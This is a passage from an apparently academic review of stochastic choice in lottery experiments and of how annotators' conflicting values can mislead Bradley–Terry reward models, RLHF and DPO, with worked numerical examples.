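In a typical question, a risky lottery pays 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens, depending on the roll of a four-sided die, and a safe lottery pays 32, 45, 45 or 56. The risky lottery pays more on average (50 tokens against 44.5). Someone who picks the risky lottery now and the safe one later may have misjudged one of them or be indifferent between the two. They may also feel differently about risk at different times, have no settled view of how much safety is worth, or have switched on purpose.

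### Switching on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, looked for deliberate switching. Their 80 participants answered ten lottery questions three times each, with other questions in between, and did not know that any would repeat. Later, after the researchers told them that the questions would repeat, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row.

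When questions were repeated without warning, 90 percent of participants gave different answers to the same question at least once. When participants were told about the repeats, 71 percent still did. When they could pay a small fee to let a coin flip decide, 29 percent did so at least once. Nearly all the switching occurred on "hard" questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. Of the participants who switched during the announced repeats, 79 percent said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

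Agranov and Ortoleva explain this with a model in which a person has several utility functions and judges each lottery by the least favorable one. Suppose lottery X is worth $10 and lottery Y is worth $4 under one function, and the reverse is true under another. The person treats each lottery as worth $4. A coin flip between them is worth more than $4 under both functions, so the person prefers the flip. Deliberate switching can therefore be a response to value conflict, since this person has not settled on one way of valuing the lotteries.

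The announced repeats show deliberate switching only if people's preferences stay the same between repeats and they don't think further about the lotteries. Agranov and Ortoleva accept that a random utility model with a fresh draw for each repeat would also fit their data. Announcing the repeats may also have suggested to participants that they should vary their answers.

In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli reran the experiment with 49 students and found similar rates: 84 percent switched at least once during unannounced repeats and 65 percent during announced ones. But on the hard questions, students who switched during unannounced repeats were not significantly more likely to switch during announced ones, which weakens the case that both kinds of switching have a common cause.

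They also recorded the path of each student's mouse, since a more curved path suggests that the person was still drawn to the other option. During announced repeats, paths were curved on the first choice and much straighter afterwards, as if the students were carrying out a plan. During unannounced repeats, the paths stayed equally curved. Adamo and Coricelli think these students were balancing their answers across trials, but they may simply have weighed the lotteries afresh each time.

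### Closeness in value

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, attribute most switching to a strength-of-preference effect, in which people are less consistent when two options are closer in value. People also make more mistakes about which of two lines is longer when the lengths are similar, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think the brain computes values with some noise.

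Agranov and Ortoleva had argued against this explanation because differences in expected utility predicted little once they controlled for which questions were hard. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that this analysis was confounded, because the lotteries' average payoffs differed by 15 to 60 tokens in the easy questions but by at most 7.25 in the hard ones. Agranov and Ortoleva had picked the questions in a pilot, labelling a question easy if most people quickly chose the same lottery. Since people choose faster when options are further apart in value, the labels already contained most of the information about how close the lotteries were.

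In the first of three new experiments, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students the seven original questions and 30 new ones, most with intermediate differences between the lotteries. Each question appeared four times, unannounced. The researchers estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 other questions, so that they did not measure closeness and switching from the same choices. The students gave the same answer all four times in 81 percent of cases. They switched more when the lotteries were closer, and the correlation between average distance and average consistency was 0.71.

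Closeness is a much weaker predictor of how consistently a particular student answers a particular question, explaining only about 5 percent of the variation. Four answers give only a rough measure of consistency, so no predictor could explain all the variation. But on the seven original questions, adding labels for the type of question raised the explained share from 8 to 25 percent. The labels may capture closeness that the researchers' estimates missed, or some other kind of difficulty. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* reports a similarly weak link for choices from a continuous range of options, where an index of difficulty explained 1.4 percent of the variation in inconsistency.

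### Do people want the mixtures they produce?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also tested directly whether students switched deliberately. After the repeated choices, the students saw each pair of lotteries again and chose one of five urns, which gave a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent chance of getting one of the two lotteries. If students had switched to create their preferred mixture, the urn they chose should match their earlier answers. For example, someone who picked the risky lottery in three of the four repeats should choose a 75 percent chance of it.

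Students chose a mixed urn in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total, but the urn's proportions matched their earlier answers in only 15 percent of those cases. Some mismatches are expected by chance, because a student who mentally flips a coin for each of four choices will pick each option twice only 37.5 percent of the time. But if every student had randomized in the proportions of their chosen urn, about 40 percent of the cases would have matched. In 61 percent of the 945 cases, the student had not switched at all. Students had switched in 716 cases overall, and they turned down the chance to mix in about half of them.

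People also rarely pay to randomize. In the third experiment, 221 online participants took a free coin flip 11.9 percent of the time, but only 4.5 percent when it cost 10 to 50 pence. Three-quarters of them never paid for one. Without the coin option, their four answers to the same question differed in 32 percent of cases. Afterwards, 198 participants said they had noticed the repeated questions, and 167 of them said they had tried to be consistent. Of the other 31, 12 described changing their minds and 10 described hedging.

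Evidence that people choose a coin flip because the lotteries are close is mixed. In the third experiment, closeness did not significantly predict coin flips. In the second, the researchers halved all the prizes on some questions, which brought the lotteries closer together, and coin flips rose from 4.7 to 5.5 percent. But halving the prizes also gives people less reason to care which lottery they get. This explanation fits the results better, because coin flips rose more on the easy questions (from 4.2 to 8.7 percent) than on the hard ones (from 4.7 to 6.2 percent).

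### Close in value without a trade-off

One of the seven original questions offered 103 tokens for certain or 98 tokens for certain. The options are about as close in average payoff as those in the hard questions, but one is better whatever the person thinks about risk. The first experiment therefore allows this comparison:

| Type of question | Difference in average payoff | Cases in which the student switched |
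|---|---|---|
| Hard (four questions) | 0 to 7.25 tokens | 50.5% |
| Easy (two questions) | 15 and 50.5 tokens | 1.5% |
| 103 or 98 tokens for certain | 5 tokens | 3.9% |

The easy questions also involved a slight trade-off, because the lottery with the lower average had the highest single prize. So students switched often when the options were close and involved a trade-off, but rarely when only one of these was true.

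Bhatia and Loomes cited similar results. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that such results are a problem for models that add separate noise to each option's value, as the usual derivation of Bradley–Terry does, but not for models in which a person's attitude to risk varies between occasions. Error could also explain the results if people make mistakes mainly when weighing advantages against each other. Comparing 103 with 98 requires no weighing, and the experiment had only one question of this kind.

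Some switches are plain errors. Twelve of Adamo and Coricelli's 49 students switched at least once on questions where one lottery was never worse than the other and sometimes better. None switched on these questions when the researchers announced the repeats.

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, measured conflict more directly. They gave 109 students in Rome seven lottery questions with trade-offs and three where one lottery was clearly better. Each question appeared four times unannounced and three times in a row. The researchers counted a question as a conflict if the average payoff, the chance of winning nothing and the chance of winning the top prize did not all favor the same lottery. The odds that a student chose differently from their first answer were about 2.4 times as high on these questions as on the others.

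Manghi and colleagues conclude that switching depends on conflict and not on differences in average payoff. But in the same analysis, students switched significantly less when the average payoffs were further apart, so these differences seem to matter too. The evidence for conflict is also limited because it comes from only seven questions.

In a further analysis, conflict was associated with more switching only when the student chose the lottery with the better chance of the top prize. Manghi and colleagues suggest that students occasionally tried for that prize on purpose. But part of this association follows from the definition of switching, because a student who first chose the safer lottery can switch only by choosing the riskier one.

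### Changing but orderly preferences

A person can switch choices even if their preferences are coherent at any one time. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, examined choices between lotteries of a kind that psychologists had used to argue that people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They found that the choices were consistent with people ranking the lotteries on each occasion, possibly with ties, and changing their rankings between occasions.

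*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* gives a simple test for rankings without ties. For any three options, the choice probabilities must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

In the earlier cycle, an annotator picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. A mixture of rankings can still explain these choices, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the maximum such a mixture allows. If each figure were 80 percent, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and no mixture of rankings could explain the choices.

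Passing the test doesn't show that the person's preferences changed. Every set of Bradley–Terry probabilities passes it, including those of someone with one fixed ranking who makes errors.

Birnbaum objects to an earlier analysis by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober that assumed a new random ranking for every choice. In *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) instead assume that a person's true preferences stay the same within a block of questions but may differ between blocks. If someone answers the same question differently within a block, the model treats this as error. More disagreement between blocks than within them suggests that the person's preferences changed. The model can separate error from changed preferences only by assuming that preferences are fixed within a block, but a person's weight on safety could also change within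 one.

### Indifference and incomplete preferences

Some people may switch because they have no preference between the options. Gerasimou (2021) studied this with gift cards in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, extending a forced-choice experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues. The 138 participants could select as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus. The experimenter then drew one menu at random. Participants who had selected everything on it received one of its options at random. The others chose again from that menu, and received less cash if they picked something they had not selected before.

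Participants selected both options on 16 percent of the two-option menus. A consistent ranking came close to fitting the choices of 100 participants, and for 83 percent of them the best-fitting ranking included at least one tie. So indifference between gift cards of equal value seems common. But someone who can't compare two options might also select both, and the experiment did not test whether a small improvement to one option would break the ties.

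Other researchers have looked for incomplete preferences, where a person neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good. Adamo and Coricelli describe an experiment in which Cettolin and Riedl (2019) repeatedly asked people to choose a lottery with known odds, one with unknown odds, or a random mixture of the two. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite this study and one by Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) as evidence for incomplete preferences.

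The range over which people choose to mix can help distinguish incompleteness from indifference. If an experimenter improves one lottery step by step, an indifferent person should want to mix at one step at most. In a later experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva found people who mixed over a range of steps, but acknowledged that people who are merely imprecise about their preferences could do the same.

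Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that incompleteness alone does not explain why people switch more when options are closer. It would explain this only if preferences were also more incomplete near indifference. Levi's account roughly meets this condition, because a large enough raise makes law better than music on every permissible weighting. Incompleteness is therefore compatible with a strength-of-preference effect.

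### When people can leave it to a coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. In a pilot study with 15 questions, 62 participants could choose to "flip a coin", while another 60 had to pick a patient. For each question, the researchers counted the votes for the more popular and the less popular patient:

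| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Choice required | 751 | 149 | n/a |

With coin choices left out, the more popular patient received 88.7 percent of the votes, compared with 83.4 percent when participants had to choose a patient. These shares should have been the same if people who chose the coin had the same preferences as everyone else. Counting each coin choice as half a vote for each patient gave the more popular patient only 77.3 percent, which should have matched the forced-choice share if the coin meant indifference. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both hypotheses (p < 0.01), but their test seems to treat votes as independent even though each participant cast 15.

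If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that about 71 percent of the coin votes would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many people who chose the coin therefore leaned toward one patient. In one example, two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when it was available, even though the heavier drinker had no offsetting advantage. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people may have thought a coin was fairer, or wanted to avoid responsibility.

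Their second study compared models of when people choose the coin. Each possible response gets a score, and its probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all three responses. Two of the models give the coin a fixed score, λ, and score a choice of patient P over patient Q as follows:

- **Closeness:** P's total value minus Q's total value.
- **Conflict:** P's advantage over Q on the feature where P does worst by comparison.

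Suppose P is 3 points ahead on age, level on drinking and 1 point behind on dependents, and λ is 1. Under the closeness model, P scores 2 and Q scores −2, so the person chooses the coin 27 percent of the time. Under the conflict model, P scores −1 and Q scores −3, so the person chooses the coin 87 percent of the time.

McElfresh and colleagues fitted each model to half of each participant's 40 answers, tested it on the other half, and found no clear winner. Among the 106 participants who had used the coin at least once, the closeness model predicted best for 29 and the conflict model for none. A model in which people choose the coin when both patients are attractive candidates was best for 22, and a small neural network was best for 30.

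This counts against an extreme version of value conflict. In their conflict model, P's score is −1 whether P leads on age by 3 points or 30, so the person would choose the coin about 88 percent of the time even with the larger lead. Someone with unsettled weights would choose P if the lead on age were large enough.

The researchers also fitted the models to 132 people who had to choose a patient. The conflict model was best for two of them. The closeness model was best for 26, and its opposite, in which people want to flip a coin when the patients are far apart, was best for 31. These two models predicted the typical participant's answers equally well, so the researchers could learn little from the forced choices about when people would have preferred not to decide.

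### From lotteries to options that differ in kind

Closeness in value explains much of why people switch more on some lottery questions than on others. It is less clear what closeness means when a person has to trade one advantage against another. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimated a single attitude to risk for each person and used it to give each lottery a single value. This avoids using the same choices twice, but it assumes that the person compares the lotteries on one scale.

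The risky and safe lotteries from the start of this section show why this matters. Suppose a person values x tokens at x to the power α, where a lower α means more aversion to risk:

| α | Value of the risky lottery | Value of the safe lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| 0.9 | 32.7 | 30.4 |

A person whose α is always 0.7 is almost indifferent between the lotteries, so small errors will make them switch. Another person may switch because their α is 0.5 on some occasions and 0.9 on others, even though they have a definite preference each time. If a researcher estimated a single α of about 0.7 for this second person, the lotteries would again look close in value. That closeness would correctly predict switching, even though the cause was a changing trade-off between payoff and safety.

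The estimated amount of noise has a similar problem. *What Does Structural Noise Measure?* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi, 2026) studied portfolio choices and showed that the noise term in a random utility model includes systematic behavior that the assumed utility function can't represent. A high noise estimate may therefore result from the researcher using the wrong utility function rather than from the person choosing carelessly.

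These problems are likely to be worse for the annotator who picks the blunt answer A over the kind answer B six times in ten. Lotteries have payoffs in a common unit, so researchers can use choices about other lotteries to predict how close two of them are, but accuracy and kindness have no common unit. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the annotator's ten choices would put A and B 0.405 points apart, but that gap is calculated from the six-to-four split, so researchers can't use it to explain the split. They could estimate the gap from the annotator's choices between other answers, but they would still be assuming that the annotator trades accuracy against kindness at a stable rate.

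Some evidence suggests that people also switch outside gambling. Agranov and Ortoleva ran two short experiments, each asking one question three times in a row. Thirty-four percent of participants changed their answer to a question about receiving different amounts of money at different times, and 42 percent changed their answer to one about dividing money between participants. Dividing money can set a person's own gain against fairness, so it is closer to the annotator's choice than a lottery is. But with only one question per experiment, we can't tell whether people switched because the options were close in value or because they had no settled way to weigh them.

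## What does a reward model learn from an annotator whose values conflict?

If an annotator's inconsistent choices are errors around one fixed reward, developers can largely correct for them by collecting more labels. But if the inconsistency comes from a value conflict, a reward model can fit the labels perfectly and still rank the answers wrongly.

### The best case for the error reading

Suppose each answer has one fixed value to the annotator, and each label is a random draw with the probability that Bradley–Terry gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note that many comparisons of each pair would then recover the values, up to a constant added to all of them. For the annotator who picks A over B six times in ten, the estimated score difference is 0.405. Its standard error is 0.65 after ten comparisons, which leaves even the sign uncertain, and 0.065 after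 1,000 comparisons with the same split.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general version in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* If some set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the true choice probabilities, training on unlimited data finds it. Otherwise, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how well reward models tolerate such errors. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the annotator, and its scores served as the true values. The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and labelled 300,000 pairs of these responses. In one version, the higher-scoring response always won. In the other, they drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed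 33.6 percent of the labels. They then trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 labels and used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts.

With clean labels, the gain in true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. The trend held when a third of the labels were wrong, though the fit was slightly looser. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, the curve explained 99 percent of the variation in the gain with clean labels and 95 percent when a third were wrong.

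Their proof scores each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. As each response is compared with more of the others, the errors average out, and the response with the highest share comes close to having the highest true value.

So a reward model can tolerate many wrong labels when the errors come from random draws around a single score. Aouad and colleagues generated every wrong label this way and left tests with human preferences to future work. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people's inconsistencies arise the same way.

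### Three answers on two kinds of day

Now take an annotator who makes no errors but whose weights on accuracy and kindness vary, as in the random-weight models. On half of all days, they give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and kindness 0.2. On the other half, the weights are the other way round. They compare a blunt answer A, a kind answer B and a compromise C:

| Answer | Accuracy, kindness | Value on accuracy days | Value on kindness days | Average value |
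|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 0, 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Better version of C | 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the original C, the annotator ranks the answers A, C, B on accuracy days and B, C, A on kindness days, so each answer beats each of the others exactly half the time. Bradley–Terry fits these choices perfectly by giving all three the same score, even though C is worth less on average than A or B.

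If the better version replaces C, the rankings on both kinds of day, the data and the scores all stay the same, but the new C is now the best of the three on average.

A comparison records which answer is better that day, but not by how much. On accuracy days, the original C is 4 points behind A and 2 ahead of B, while the better version of C is 2 points behind A and 4 ahead of B. Any compromise worth between 2 and 8 points produces the same labels, so more comparisons of these three pairs would only confirm the even splits.

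Averaging the values assumes that a point is worth the same on both kinds of day, and someone who doubts that values share a scale could reject that assumption. But Levi's account also separates the two versions of C without averaging. If the annotator considers every accuracy weight from 0.2 to 0.8 permissible, they may choose the better version, because it is the best answer for weights between 0.4 and 0.6. The original C is not the best answer at any weight.

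The even splits also can't show that the annotator's values conflict. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a 50–50 split in forced choices could come from pure noise, two stable groups who disagree, or people who would have called a tie or declined to choose. No test based only on such data can tell two of these cases apart with better than 50% accuracy on both. Their groups are made up of different annotators, but the same arithmetic applies to one person who favors accuracy on some days and kindness on others.

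The example is extreme because the annotator has only two sets of weights and never makes a mistake. If the accuracy weight varied evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the annotator would pick A over the original C two-thirds of the time and over the better version of C one-third of the time. Bradley–Terry would then rank both versions correctly.

Response errors would also help, because they are more common when two answers are close in value. If the annotator made logistic errors at temperature 1, they would pick A over the original C 55 percent of the time and over the better version of C 45 percent of the time. The scores would be in the right order but only 0.20 apart, while the values differ by 1 point on average.

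However, errors don't guarantee the right order. Suppose one answer is 10 points better than another on 40 percent of days and 2 points worse on the rest. It is 2.8 points better on average, but with the same errors, the annotator picks it only 47 percent of the time.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's label but is not part of the reward model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the objective they have in mind, or a random error in judging an answer. The term therefore covers both readings of inconsistency, noise and value conflict. In the three-answer example, the hidden context is the kind of day.

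Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from a voting method named after an 18th-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation back to Zermelo and give a short proof. Assume that each answer can have any score and that all pairs appear equally often:

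1. At the lowest loss, raising or lowering A's score slightly makes no difference to the loss.
2. This happens when the average probability of winning that the model predicts for A equals the average in the data.
3. The predicted average rises with A's score, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

This is the same share of wins that Aouad and colleagues used to average out errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, except for some unusual distributions, this share ranks answers by their average value to the annotator if the hidden context shifts each answer's value independently and with the same distribution. Independent mistakes in judging answers could meet this condition, but the changing weights in the example don't, because they move A and B by 3 points in opposite directions and leave C unchanged.

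They also proved that, without such conditions, no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends this to any case with at least two options, two types of user and choice probabilities that change continuously with value. The only alternatives are to accept an approximation or to collect information about the annotators.

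Because Borda counts depend on the other answers, adding a fourth answer can change the order of the first three. Suppose D scores 3 on both accuracy and kindness, so it is worth 3 points every day. It loses to the original C every time but splits evenly with A and with B. C now wins two-thirds of its comparisons on average, while A and B still win half. C's fitted score is therefore 0.53 higher than A's and B's, although C is still worth less on average than either.

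*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this kind of aggregation can produce chatbots that feel like "the safe average", even without explicit safety training. With the original C, the safe answer wins because it never comes last, and how far it falls short doesn't count. With the better version of C, the labels and scores would be the same, but C would deserve to win.

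Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in real labels. In one part of a public Anthropic dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other they chose the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm, a reward model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52 percent of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness labels did so 4 percent of the time. A model trained on both, without information about which objective each label followed, preferred the harmful response 25 percent of the time. The conflict here came from the labelling instructions, but a person who switches between the same two objectives would create the same problem for the reward model.

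Their remedy was to estimate a range of values for each response instead of a single score. Judging responses by the bottom of the range cut the rate for one such model from 32 to 13 percent. This would not help with the original three answers, because evenly split choices are consistent with any range. Including D provides some evidence, since C always beats D while A splits evenly with both C and D, which suggests that A's value varies more than C's.

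### From the reward to the policy

Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of training the policy on the learned scores:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × score).

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and k is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is weaker. If A, B and C have equal scores, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't shift the policy away from the original C or toward the better version.

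In practice, the fitted scores would not be exactly equal. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, chance alone would typically put two answers' scores about 0.05 apart. If k is 10, that gap multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 1.7.

Policy training can also turn a moderate conflict into a policy that nearly always produces the same answer. Suppose 60 percent of days are accuracy days, so the annotator picks A over B, A over C, and C over B 60 percent of the time each. The closest Bradley–Terry fit puts A 0.27 above C and C 0.27 above B. If the starting policy produces each answer equally often and k is 10, the trained policy produces A 93 percent of the time, although A is the annotator's least favorite answer on 40 percent of days. In the example with D, it produces C 99 percent of the time.

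As the penalty approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer, which Raheja and Pochhi call preference collapse. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model but has the same problem, since Gölz and colleagues show that it is equivalent to standard RLHF in their analysis.

An alternative called Nash learning looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against any other policy's. In the example with D, it would rule out D, but its objective would not favor C over A or B. It still could not distinguish the two versions of C, because the labels are the same.

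Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the best achievable average value by the trained policy's average value. They study many users with different values and some response error, but the calculation is the same if the users are replaced by separate occasions on which one person chooses. In the worst case, this ratio grows in proportion to how sharply choices respond to value, even for the best possible method that gets one comparison per occasion. For standard RLHF with a limit on how far the policy can move, it can grow exponentially. In the three-answer example the ratio is only 1.2, because a policy that always gives A or B scores 5 points and one that always gives the better version of C scores 6.

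A policy that received the kind of day as input could do better than any of these by giving A on accuracy days and B on kindness days, which would score 8 points every time.

### Is the frequency itself a weak preference?

One defence of the standard method is that choice frequencies are useful whatever causes them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a choice frequency can reveal a weak preference, and they call training on it defensible unless the variation comes from the wording or order of the answers.

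In the three-answer example, the defence works if developers want an answer that the annotator would choose over a random alternative on a random day. A, B and C are equally good for that purpose, so equal scores are correct. Borda counts also limit the influence of extreme values. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be bad if it ignores people with a lot at stake, or good if serving the most extreme preferences would be dangerous.

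But the frequency doesn't measure strength of preference. The annotator prefers A to B by 6 points on accuracy days and B to A by 6 points on kindness days. Together, these two strong preferences produce an even split, which an indifferent person could also produce.

Pairwise comparisons record which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. People would choose both improvements almost every time, so Bradley–Terry would give them about the same score difference, though the medical correction matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can use comparisons alone to always find the model a developer most prefers, even when the developer has a single, consistent preference.

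Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. These answers took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than ordinary comparisons. A model trained on them predicted unseen amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on comparisons, though we expect some advantage because only the first model was trained on amounts.

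In the three-answer example, dollar amounts would recover the missing information. Suppose each point is worth a dollar. The annotator would pay $4 to replace the original C with A on accuracy days, and $2 to replace A with C on kindness days. Averaged over both kinds of day, A is worth $1 more than C. With the better version of C, the amounts are $2 and $4, so C is worth $1 more than A. This method requires the annotator to price accuracy and kindness consistently from day to day, which may be hard for someone who has no settled way to trade one against the other. The amounts in the study were also hypothetical.

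### What is the annotator's judgment for?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority over how the system should behave. Coyne mainly discusses disagreement between annotators, but the distinction also affects how to interpret one person's inconsistency.

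**Extension.** If the annotator stands in for the designers, the designers' view is the standard. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this group because its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Suppose the designers always give accuracy a weight of 0.8. The annotator's answers on kindness days are then errors, even though they match the annotator's preferences at the time. More labels wouldn't correct these errors, because they consistently favor kindness and the data would converge on an even split. Clearer instructions or screening might help. InstructGPT's developers usually turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time, and this annotator would agree with the designers only half the time.

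Coyne reads Anthropic's 2022 work this way because annotators could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. How to treat inconsistency depends on the question being asked. If the question is which answer finds more of a story's faults, the annotator's feelings about kindness are irrelevant, and averaging can remove independent mistakes. If the question is what a community prefers, Coyne recommends keeping the percentages instead of reducing them to a yes or no. But one person's repeated answers are a poor guide to how a community divides, because they show how that person varies.

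Coyne doubts that a single annotator has any authority over a system, but thinks a representative group might. Its members' answers would then be more like votes than measurements. If one member votes for A on some days and B on others, the designers would have to decide whether that counts as a tie or as two decisions for different circumstances. They would also have to defend the Borda count as a voting rule, since a good fit to the votes doesn't make it a fair way to combine them.

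Many instructions don't make clear what role the annotator should take. Coyne notes that the InstructGPT annotators, who were told to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", could have applied company policy, community standards or their own views. The same annotator could also switch between these standards from day to day, which would add another hidden context to the data.

Coyne mainly recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and deciding what role annotators should play in each. In the three-answer example, annotators could rate accuracy and kindness separately, and their ratings would be the same on both kinds of day. The designers would then have to choose the weights openly, instead of letting them depend on how many labels came from accuracy days.

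## What does the temperature measure?

Researchers usually allow for unreliable annotators by adjusting the temperature, T, or its inverse, β = 1/T, often called the rationality coefficient. A higher β means more consistent choices. Comparisons alone can't determine β, so researchers need extra assumptions to estimate it. Even then, a person whose values conflict can get the same low β as a careless one.

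### Comparisons fix only a product

With β written out, Bradley–Terry sets the log odds of choosing A over B equal to

β × (v(A) − v(B)).

The annotator's six-to-four split between the blunt answer A and the kind answer B therefore fits two explanations equally well: a β of 1 with a value difference of 0.4, or a β of 0.1 with a difference of 4. Comparisons with other answers don't help distinguish them, because multiplying every value by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability unchanged.

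Reward-model training avoids this problem by setting β to 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for example, includes a noise scale for annotators but sets it to 1 "for simplicity". As Sun and colleagues note, the utilities then absorb the true scale. Hess and Rose make the same point about models of consumer and travel choices in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* The data determine only the product of β and the utilities, so setting β to 1 is not a finding about how reliable people are.

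The problem appears when researchers compare datasets. Suppose two groups have the same tastes, but the second answers more erratically. A logit model will give the second group smaller coefficients for every product feature, so that group will seem to care less about all of them. Swait and Louviere (1993) warned marketing researchers about this problem in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* and proposed a test of whether two sets of coefficients differ only by a common factor.

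Even a common factor is ambiguous. If one annotator has coefficients of 2 for accuracy and 1 for kindness, and another has 4 and 2, the second may choose more consistently or may care twice as much about both. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the view that many differences between consumers arise because some people choose more randomly. Hess and Rose object that tastes can also rise and fall together. When a model with a separate random scale for each person fits better, they attribute the improvement to its more flexible distribution of tastes.

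The same reasoning applies to one person on two days. If both of an annotator's coefficients double on Tuesday, the annotator may have been more attentive or may have cared more. But if the coefficients change from 2 and 1 to 1 and 2, a change in β can't explain this, because it would have moved both in the same direction.

### What else a researcher has to know

To estimate β separately, a researcher needs something besides the choices to fix the unit of value.

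One way to estimate β is to tell people what to value. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues gave people a known reward function for moving around a grid of colored cells and asked for feedback that followed it. Since the researchers knew the value differences, they could calculate β from the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward of this kind. However, an assigned reward settles every trade-off in advance, so a β measured this way reflects how reliably someone follows given weights and leaves out any difficulty they have in choosing their own.

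Another option is to assume that several people share the same values. *Relatively Rational* (2024) shows that their choices then reveal the ratios between their βs without calibration. If one annotator's log odds for A over B are 0.8 and another's are 0.4, the first has twice the β. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for annotators whose sets of comparisons overlap. The data determine the annotators' coefficients relative to one another but can't rule out that every coefficient and every value has the opposite sign. If the annotators weigh accuracy and kindness differently, this method can misclassify the difference as unreliability.

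Money can also provide the unit. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), people compare options that include payments, and the model assumes that each extra dollar adds one unit of utility. β can then be estimated from how sharply their choices respond to the payments. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Liu, 2026) estimates a person's utility function and the size of their errors together, using prior information about their attitude to risk.

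*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes the unit by requiring a person's weights on several scores to add up to 1. The scores are scaled so that no weighted difference exceeds 1. Without a temperature, the model could therefore only predict choice probabilities between 27 and 73 percent. In this model, the estimate of the temperature T depends on how the scores are scaled.

### Two other numbers with similar names

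Direct preference optimization (DPO) has its own β. The developer chooses this number, and it doesn't describe the annotator. DPO sets the predicted log odds that the annotator prefers A to B equal to

β × (the change in the policy's log odds of producing A rather than B),

where the change is measured from the starting policy. To fit a six-to-four split, this product has to be 0.405. If the developer sets β to 1, training multiplies the policy's odds of A over B by 1.5. If the developer sets it to 0.1, training multiplies them by about 57. The labels and the predicted choice probability are the same in both cases.

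The two βs still interact. If the annotator's temperature is 2 but the developer assumes 1, the learned differences are half the true ones. The policy then moves only as far as it would with the true values and a DPO β twice as high.

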